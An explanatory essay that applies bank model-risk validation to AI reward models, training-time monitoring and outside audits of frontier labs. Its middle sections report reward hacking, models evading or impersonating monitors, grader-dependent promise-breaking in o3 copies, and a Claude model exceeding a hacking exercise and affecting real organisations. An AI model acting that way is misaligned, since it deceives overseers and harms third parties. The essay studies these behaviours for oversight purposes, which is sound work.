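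The number of labeled comparisons matters too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A lab with 100,000 comparisons may still have only a few hundred about medicines.

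The next check is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the reward model gives the rater's choice the higher score. Raters are inconsistent, so the ceiling for this accuracy is below 100%. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, simulated this inconsistency by drawing labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from those the true scores would have given, so even a perfect reward model would have matched only about 66%. On such data, 65% accuracy would be excellent, and 80% would suggest that test pairs had leaked into the training set. A lab can estimate its own ceiling by having several people label the same pairs.

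Calibration is separate from accuracy. If the formula gives one answer an 80% chance of being preferred in each of 1,000 pairs, raters should have chosen that answer in about 800 of them. Doubling every score would leave the accuracy unchanged, because the order stays the same, but would turn a predicted 73% into 88%. Banks have the same problem when a credit model ranks borrowers correctly but gets their default rates wrong. For a lab, calibration matters most when engineers add several reward signals together. If one reward model's scores are twice as spread out as they should be, that model has twice the intended influence on the total.

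Reviewers can test for known biases by editing answers. They might take 500 correct answers, pad each with repetition and score both versions. If the padding adds 0.4 points on average, the formula gives a typical padded answer a 60% chance of beating the original. For the hypothetical update that teaches an assistant to be brief, they should also delete necessary warnings and check whether the scores rise, because training will tend to remove warnings if they do.

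Correcting for a bias is harder than finding it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Finally, the reviewers should try answers unlike the training data, such as very long ones, fluent nonsense, or answers that include a note to the grader. The best source of such answers is probably a model trained against an earlier version of the reward model, because its answers show what training for a high score produces.

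### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Public benchmarks offer a check that doesn't depend on the lab's own data. *RewardBench* (2024) gives a reward model a prompt with one good and one bad answer, and counts how often the good answer scores higher. It covers chat, reasoning and safety.

A high RewardBench score is poor evidence that a reward model provides a good training signal. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results after training. A bank that used a benchmark with this flaw to choose among top-ranked credit models would tend to pick a worse one.

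*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement for RewardBench that uses new human-written prompts instead of prompts from existing tests. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and their scores correlate strongly with how well they work in use.

Some of the 20-point drop probably comes from the format. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the new benchmark as 1,865 cases in six groups, most of which offer one good answer and three bad ones. Random guessing on those scores 25% instead of 50%. A reward model that beats any single bad answer 90% of the time would beat all three only about 73% of the time, if the three results were independent.

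The stronger correlation makes RewardBench 2 a reasonable way to reject a bad reward model. A high score is weaker evidence that a reward model is good, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of answers. The model in training will write new answers, and it will write more of whichever kind the reward model overrates.

### When lenders responded to the model

Banks have seen a model fail because people changed their behaviour in response to it. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied US subprime mortgages that lenders made between 1997 and 2006 and securitised, or sold to investors. The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% to almost 85% over the period.

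A lender who keeps a loan has reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure and whether an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Investors who bought loans couldn't verify such "soft" information, so they priced loans on "hard" information such as credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender who planned to sell the loan therefore gained little from collecting soft information.

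In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in borrowers' interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that other information, including what lenders learned by asking questions, had become less important.

The economists then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later ones. It predicted too few defaults, and the errors generally grew as securitisation increased. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, large loans relative to the value of the house, or little documentation, for whom soft information had mattered most.

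A test within the early period would not have revealed the problem. When Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to poorly documented loans from the first years and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was about zero. The pattern in the early loans was real, but it held only while lenders kept asking about things the model did not include.

House prices also began to fall for the later loans, which explains part of the failure. The economists refitted the model on more recent loans and gave it the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which nobody could have known at the time. About half of the error remained.

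Meanwhile, the average credit score in the sample rose from 611 to 636. Anyone watching only that number would have thought the borrowers were getting safer. *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), the published version of the study, describes an incentive for lenders to make loans that look good on the reported characteristics, even if unreported ones imply a worse borrower.

Training puts more direct pressure on a model than these lenders did. The lenders changed their behavior over several years, and most were probably just saving effort. A training run pushes towards high scores in every round, so it can favor answers the reward model overrates even if nobody intends this. However, the lab can look at the new answers the same day, while the investors had to wait up to two years for defaults.

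### How far can training push a reward model?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens as this pressure increases. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then either selected answers that scored well on a smaller model or trained a language model to produce them, and used the gold model's scores to check whether the answers had really improved.

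The simplest method was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means more pressure. To measure how far this moves the chosen answers from the model's ordinary ones, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the chosen answers, of ln(p_new / p_old), where the two probabilities are the chance of getting that answer with and without the selection. For best-of-n, they calculated it as:

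KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed a simple curve:

R = d(a − bd)

The constant a describes how fast answers improve at first, and b describes how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the true reward is a²/(4b). Larger reward models and more data gave better results.

As an illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.25:

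| n | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true reward peaks near n = 148 and then falls, a decline called over-optimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d. Between n = 148 and n = 10,000, that score would rise by 43% while the true reward would fall by 19%.

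Random error in the scores can't explain the decline on its own. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores 3 points above average is about 1.5 points better than average in true quality. The lab gets half the improvement it expected, but optimizing harder for the score still raises quality. For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest-scoring answers, for example because the reward model badly overrates some unusual kind of answer.

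An ordinary held-out test contains few high-scoring answers. If it uses 1,000 pairs of answers from the starting model, about 13 of those 2,000 answers would be among the top 1 in 148 by score. There is an 82% chance that none would be among the top 1 in 10,000, so the test provides almost no evidence about the answers that heavy optimisation would select.

Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, R = d(a − b ln d), and required far more KL for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another. Penalizing distance from the starting model didn't improve the true reward at any given distance. The penalty had an effect like stopping training earlier, though the researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings.

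### What later work confirmed and revised

Some newer methods train on the raters' choices directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that these methods also over-optimise, with the same rise and fall in true quality. It measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic curve in d did about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

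Gao and colleagues could not determine exactly how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad and colleagues measured this using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this law, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the best achievable improvement by only about 11%.

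Their theory also suggests how far to train. If K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons, the improvement grows with:

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M plus a constant, further training has no more information to use and may only exploit errors. Ten times as much data would therefore justify raising K by at most about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

This is a better basis for a stopping rule than a fixed number of training steps, but it does not give the number. The constant depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. The experiments also used a gold model instead of people, and approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting answers instead of training a model. A lab would have to find its own limit from earlier runs with the same method.

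### Automatic graders have the same problem

Even if an automatic grader, such as a set of program tests or a language-model judge, uses no human comparisons, a model can still learn to score well on it in ways the developers did not intend, which is called reward hacking.

A grader with a very low error rate can still train a model to cheat. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at programming tasks that are too hard for it. None succeeds honestly, but ten pass because the program stores the expected answers. The grader is wrong on only 0.1% of attempts, which would look fine in a validation report. But all ten rewarded attempts cheated, so training reinforces only cheating.

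Before training, reviewers can give the grader solutions they know to be bad, such as programs that store answers, alter the tests or report success without doing the work. They can test a language-model judge on the same benchmarks as a reward model. *Beyond Rubrics* tested judges on five of the six groups in RewardBench 2 and shuffled the answers so that a judge would gain nothing by habitually picking the first one.

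Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, encountered reward hacking while training a model to audit other models. They first tried two ways of scoring each investigation separately, but the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target. They also had to include harmless targets, because a model trained only on faulty ones can score well by always reporting a fault.

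A lab could add a monitor that detects cheating and lowers the reward, but training then optimizes the model against the monitor too. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out that a monitor that works early in training may miss the cheating that remains later. In earlier studies, models learned to cheat too subtly for a judge to notice, or to impersonate the judge.

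Hu and colleagues propose confining what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, then deleting those weights after training. The method also prevented some cheating that the monitors could not detect. They have tested it only with small models and simple monitors so far, but it addresses the right problem, because the model gains nothing by evading the monitor.

### When a model learns to please its grader

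A more general danger is that a model learns to work out what its grader rewards and does that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. An accurate grader will not reveal it, because if the grader rewards honesty, a model that values honesty and a model that seeks the grader's approval will both be honest.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

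They did this with copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

| | Breaks promise when grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise when grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in the run, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it expected the grader to reward. If reviewers had tested it only with a grader that rewarded honesty, it would have looked more honest than the earlier copy.

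On 14 coding tests, the later copies also followed the grader's preferred programming style more when it conflicted with what users or developers preferred. Their behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results don't establish a rate for released models, because the o3 copies had no safety training and the trend varied between tests. They also may not hold for every training run. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have done less to encourage reasoning about graders, but one attempted replication isn't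 enough to tell.

Recent theory gives some idea of which runs are at risk. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues propose a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The basic logic is that a trait spreads if attempts that show it get more reward than attempts that don't. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 1% of its attempts, and each round of training multiplies the odds of this by 1.2. After 25 rounds, it would do so in about half of its attempts.

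One hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick for one kind of programming task helps only on that kind of task, while working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy model, in which enough variety in the training tasks can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

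If this is right, a lab could validate every grader separately and still have a problem with the mixture. Adding many new kinds of task to a training run should then count as a material change, even when each new grader has passed its own review.

### Checking while the model trains

Periodic validation works when a model's inputs change little between reviews. A bank can validate a credit model in January and expect fairly similar applicants in June. A reward model scores different answers after every round of training, and the answers it overrates become more common. An accurate review may therefore be out of date within days, even if nobody has changed the reward model.

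The lab can instead save copies of the model as it trains and score each copy's answers with a held-out grader, one that plays no part in the training reward. People are best where they can judge the answers well. A language model is cheaper, but it should make different mistakes from the reward model, and it probably won't if it was trained on the same comparisons.

Suppose a lab saves five copies and, for each, asks people to make 1,000 comparisons between its answers and the starting model's:

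| Copy | Reward model's score | People prefer the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 58% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 64% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 4 | 2.3 | 65% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 61% |

The gap between copies 3 and 4 could easily be due to chance. If the comparisons are independent, a gap as large as the one between copies 3 and 5 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The lab should stop and go back to copy 3, even though the reward model gave copy 5 its highest score.

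The lab should write this rule down before the run begins, including how large a drop will stop training. Otherwise the engineers will have to weigh a rising score against a slightly worrying second number, much as OpenAI did when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The rule should also cover serious errors separately, since people may prefer a copy of the model on average even though it omits more warnings about medicines.

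A second trigger can be a KL limit based on the distance at which earlier runs began to go wrong. Either trigger alone should stop the run, because the held-out grader may miss a fault and the limit may be too high for a new reward model.

A held-out grader also becomes less reliable the more it is used to select models. Choosing the best of five copies does little to exploit its errors. But if engineers try 200 training recipes and keep the one it rates highest, they are doing a version of best-of-n sampling against the grader itself. The final review therefore needs questions and judges that nobody used to choose the model.

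When a run goes wrong, the lab can have people label the new answers and retrain the reward model on them. This is worth doing but may not be enough. In the mortgage study, refitting the default model on recent loans still left a large error. The retrained reward model needs the same checks during its own run, because training will start to push the policy toward whatever errors remain.

A stopping rule based on scores isn't enough for reward-seeking, because the model may try to satisfy the held-out grader too. The lab would need to repeat something like Højmark and colleagues' experiment on an early and a late copy of the model, to see whether the late copy's behavior depends more on what it expects the grader to reward. This takes extra training and access to the weights, so an outside auditor can't do it with the finished product alone.

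## Who validates, and with what authority

A thorough review of a frontier model requires access to its weights, training data and saved copies. A lab's own staff have that access but also a stake in the result, while outsiders have less of a stake but usually much less access. Banks have a similar problem and mostly deal with it by employing in-house validators, giving them formal powers, and having auditors and supervisors check their work.

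### A bank's validation team at work

The OCC's 2021 handbook, though now withdrawn, is still the fullest description of how such a team works. Suppose a mortgage division wants to start using a new default model on June 1. The validators find that it works well for salaried borrowers but predicts too few defaults among the self-employed. The OCC gave validators several options:

- They can allow the division to use the model only for salaried borrowers until it fixes the fault.
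- They can reject the model if the fault is too severe to fix within its design.
- If they can't finish their review by June 1, they can grant a temporary exception, with a deadline for finishing and limits on the model's use until then.

Validators send out their findings with a plan for fixing the faults. At a large bank, they are more independent if they can take concerns directly to the board.

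At a small bank, the same manager may oversee both the developers and the validators. If the two groups disagree, a management committee can vote on the dispute, typically without that manager. A lab could adopt the same rule if its developers and testers answer to one executive.

Reports to the board may list unvalidated models in use, overdue reviews, temporary exemptions and unfinished repairs. At JPMorgan, such a list might have drawn attention to the unmet conditions that reviewers had placed on the VaR model.

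Internal auditors then check the validators' work. They might pick 30 models from the inventory and compare when each was validated with when the bank started using it. For the mortgage model, they could search the loan records for self-employed applicants, since the division had agreed not to use the model on them. An auditor who helps validate models should not also judge the validation system as a whole. Auditors should examine reviews by outside consultants as rigorously as reviews by the bank's own staff.

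### Models that favored their owners

Independent review has not stopped banks from using models that understate their risk. Some of the best evidence comes from Germany, which adopted new capital rules in 2007. Banks could calculate the capital they needed for their loans using fixed percentages, as before, or their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. To use their own estimates, they needed their supervisor's approval and a risk unit independent of the staff who made the loans.

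Banks that chose the second method moved their loans to it in stages, so for several years each bank had loans under both methods. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) compared the two groups of loans in *The limits of model-based regulation*. A weak economy would have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that the default rates banks estimated to calculate capital were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For example, a bank that expected 150 defaults among 10,000 borrowers would have had between 200 and 250. Loans made under the model-based method also defaulted more often than the others, even though the models rated them as safer. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. In the 2022 version, the economists found that banks with more to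 gain from low estimates understated their risk more.

In the United States, Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared banks' estimates of the chance that the same borrower would default. They used syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company together and each makes its own estimate, so differences between the estimates can't come from differences between borrowers. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks' estimates was as large as 1 percentage point.

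The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reports that banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after accounting for some banks being consistently more optimistic than others. The pattern was strongest for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves the most capital or is hardest to disprove. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which suggests that the estimates contained less information.

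Banks' estimates can differ without bias. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues used confidential supervisory data to study the same kind of loan, and linked some of the disagreement to private information and to differences between the banks' credit models. A single low estimate is therefore weak evidence of bias, but a pattern of low estimates at the banks that most need them is much more suspicious.

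None of these economists compared banks with and without independent validators, so the bias might have been worse without the validators. But a separate risk unit and a supervisor's approval did not remove it.

An auditor can look for the same pattern at a lab, because honest mistakes should be sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Suppose a lab predicts 20 failure rates for its new versions and 16 of the predictions turn out too low. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least 16 would be too low only about 0.6% of the time. The auditor should also check whether the errors are larger when a result is close to a limit that would delay a release.

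### What the ECB's inspectors found

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, inspected their models itself. Its Targeted Review of Internal Models ran from 2016 to 2021. Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and reported more than 5,000 findings.

The ECB mostly let the banks keep their models, but it ordered them to fix the faults by set dates, and it put limits on some models in the meantime. The review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or roughly 12% of the total for the models it covered. At the basic capital requirement of 8%, that means about €22 billion more capital.

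If the banks' errors had been random, corrections in one direction should have roughly offset those in the other. The large net increase suggests that most of the errors favored the banks. But part of the increase probably has other causes. National supervisors had interpreted the rules differently before the ECB settled on one interpretation, and supervisors look harder for estimates that are too low than too high.

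This is a good argument for outside inspection, because the banks' own validators had already reviewed these models. It also shows how much work inspection takes. A lab that updates a model every ten weeks would release about 26 versions in five years.

### Who checks frontier models

Labs have internal reviewers, but their powers vary. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence on a model's most dangerous capabilities and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide whether to follow it, and a board committee oversees them. The advisory group therefore has less power than a bank validator who can restrict a model directly.

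Anthropic has published some of its internal criticism. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Anthropic also published two reviews of the report, an internal one by two colleagues and an outside one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment. Claude may catch mistakes in the argument, but a bank would not count a model's review of its own safety as independent.

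Governments also test models. Britain's AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and found that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. AISI has since changed that practice. It published a report on the incident on August 4, even though the result embarrassed both Anthropic and itself, but it has no legal power to block a release.

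Outside review can also make a lab check its own work more carefully. After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search that followed. Automated checks narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found no other cases as serious, though it could have missed behavior that it does not recognize as a problem.

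The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a bank's three lines of defence. A lab that signs it must make separate people responsible for managing serious risks, for overseeing that work, and for checking that the process is adequate. The last job can go to a head of internal audit. The lab must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the lab has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, require a lab to restrict or withdraw one, and fine a lab that refuses to comply.

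US state laws require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors contributed to each report on a new model, but it does not require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. The department therefore has experience with confidential records and powerful companies, but it will need people who understand frontier models.

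### What METR could see, publish and stop

METR's work for Anthropic shows what an outside reviewer can do with good access and little formal power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because Anthropic's models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

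That is a weak basis for approving the next version, because a more capable update undermines the main reason for thinking the old version was safe. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Their only confidential evidence was the internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

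METR had much more access for a second project, which it published on November 5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase.

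The unreleased models were important evidence. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration before they saw the internal data.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found that the August report had understated this acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

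Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much they have to take on trust.

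The terms of METR's reviews have varied a lot:

| Review | What METR saw | What the lab could block |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier evaluation for OpenAI | Some non-public information | Conclusions that depended on it |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The internal risk report, research data and staff interviews | Non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed it |

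OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR still warned readers not to treat that evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic removed nothing from the October review either. But a lab can influence a reviewer who hopes to be invited back, even if the lab has never used a veto.

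The November terms are better because a lab can't hide that it removed something important. They would not necessarily help against a lab that withheld a damaging file from the reviewers. After reviewing Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR wrote that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". A bank's internal auditors can reduce this risk by picking records themselves.

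METR has had some influence over what Anthropic writes. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions with an account of the differences.

The November findings concerned a threshold with real consequences for the company. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research. The company must observe or expect this speed, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the confidential evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic said it might "imminently" do so.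 On November 10, five days after METR's report, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

METR may have influenced that decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, since Anthropic had already said that the threshold was close. METR's estimate also could not have settled the question alone, because its range of 1.3 to 3 times spans the threshold. Anthropic's August report also lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. As with a new grader, a validator should ask for the result under both the old threshold and the new one.

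METR's agreements covered what it could see and publish, and gave it no power to delay a model or restrict its use. Such a power would have been hard to use anyway, because a lab could easily have released another version by the time the reviews came out. The October review came out 97 days after July 15, and the November review 113 days after.

### Three ways to strengthen the reviewers

A lab could start by creating an internal audit team that reports to its board. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed this for frontier developers in 2023. The team could check whether reviewers finished before the release, whether anyone removed a failed test from the final report, and whether engineers met the conditions on an approval. It would not need to repeat the technical tests, and much of the work needs ordinary audit skills. It could also see confidential material without sending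 it outside the company. But the lab would still employ the team, so its effectiveness would depend on directors who are willing to hear bad news.

The second proposal is a profession of outside auditors who work to common standards. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, wants to help create one. It has proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that labs already arrange, and the highest would be strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. Readers could see from the level how much an audit covered, which they can't learn from the word "audited" alone. Accreditation could also set minimum skills for auditors and let an outside body remove those who did poor work.

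The third is to place outsiders inside the lab. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. This could solve the timing problem, because an evaluator already there could question a new reward before training began.

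Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that a bank supervisor's authority comes from law, while Anthropic could withdraw METR's at any time. This is the plan's most serious weakness. A published, fixed-term contract would help because the lab could not end the arrangement quietly, but it would not give METR a supervisor's power to impose limits.

Legal authority alone isn't enough either. The OCC had dozens of examiners working inside JPMorgan in 2012, and it still asked no questions when the bank emailed it about the new VaR model. Resident examiners need time to read what they receive and a duty to follow up on large changes.

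Secrecy is an obstacle for all outside auditors. A lab has good reason to protect its training methods, and an auditor's copy of them would be a target for thieves. Bank supervisors handle this by seeing nearly everything and publishing very little, since US law keeps their examination reports confidential. That works because they can order a bank to change. METR can't order a lab to change, so publication is its main source of influence, and every redaction weakens that influence. A lab that wants to keep more evidence secret should therefore accept a reviewer with more power.

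Expertise will probably be harder to find than money. Suppose a proper review of an update takes four specialists ten weeks. Five labs, each updating four models every ten weeks, would together need 80 full-time specialists. Many people with the right skills work at labs, used to, or have friends who do. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job.

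People also move between bank regulators and the banks they oversee, and some rules limit this. For example, senior US examiners generally can't take a paid job at a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator. Labs and evaluators could agree to a similar waiting period without a new law, although it would make recruiting even harder.

The cost of an audit matters more to small developers. If ten specialists work on an audit for three months at $100,000 each per month, it costs $3 million. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the point above which SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties, and 60% for a start-up with $5 million. Limiting full audits to the largest developers would avoid most of this problem. US supervisors took a similar approach when they aimed the 2026 guidance mainly at large banks.

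An auditor paid by the lab it audits has a conflict of interest even if everyone is honest. The firms that arranged collateralized debt obligations paid the agencies that rated those securities AAA, and an agency that was too strict could lose the business to a rival. Banks also pay for the OCC's examinations, through compulsory fees, but they can't replace an examiner whose findings they dislike. The lab's ability to choose its auditor is therefore a bigger problem than the fact that it pays.

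Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In their experiment, published in 2013, they instead assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories polluted less.

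The economists changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much the source of the money mattered. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's honesty. Still, labs could try the same combination fairly soon by paying into a common fund, letting an outside body assign the evaluators, and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests.

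## Monitoring a version after release

An auditor who reviews a version learns how it behaved during the tests. After release, someone may load the wrong weights, or users may ask about things the tests didn't cover. Banks guard against such problems through ongoing monitoring, in which they check that the approved model is the one running and track changes in its inputs and performance.

### Is the approved version the one running?

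Bankers call this check process verification. Staff who follow the OCC handbook check data feeds and code. They also confirm that the model receives its data on time and processes it as expected, and that reports based on the output are complete. OCC (2011) warned that tools staff build for themselves, such as spreadsheets, are "particularly prone to model risk". Nine months later, JPMorgan's reviewers approved a VaR model that ran on spreadsheets.

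The handbook also applied its controls on code to formulas and software that a bank does not class as models. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance has a much shorter passage on monitoring, which covers whether a model still performs as expected but omits the checks on code and data feeds. A lab should keep those checks, because faults in serving software can spoil a model's answers even if the weights haven't changed.

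As the simplest check, a server can calculate digital fingerprints of the weights, system prompt, filters and software it has loaded each time it starts, and compare them with the inventory entry for the approved version. This catches a wrong file or an unreviewed prompt, but it would have missed Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault if the inventory listed the faulty compiler as approved.

A known-answer test can catch faults of that kind without anyone having to judge whether an answer is good. During the review, engineers record the probabilities that the approved version gives to the next piece of text at 1,000 points in a fixed set of documents. They then send the same documents to every kind of server each hour and compare the results. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so engineers first have to measure how much the probabilities normally vary. A server that gives a word 61.8% instead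 of 62% is probably fine, but one that discards the most likely word is clearly faulty.

### Wells Fargo's fee error

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, used a faulty formula for at least seven years, including more than four years after staff first noticed the problem.

When homeowners fall behind on a mortgage, a bank can change the terms of the loan instead of taking the house. From 2009, a US Treasury program paid banks to do this and set rules for who qualified. Wells Fargo's software overstated attorneys' fees when checking whether borrowers qualified, so the bank turned down some who should have received an offer.

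In *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the borrowers alleged that the program capped the fees a bank could count, but the software mistakenly added the cap to the actual fees. With a cap of $2,000 and actual fees of $1,500, it would have used $3,500.

The CFPB found in December 2022 that the error had lasted from at least 2011 until April 2018. The bank noticed the error in late 2013 and concluded after a review that it had not affected anyone's chance of a modification, but tried to correct the formula anyway. In March 2018 the bank discovered that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to make offers to some borrowers.

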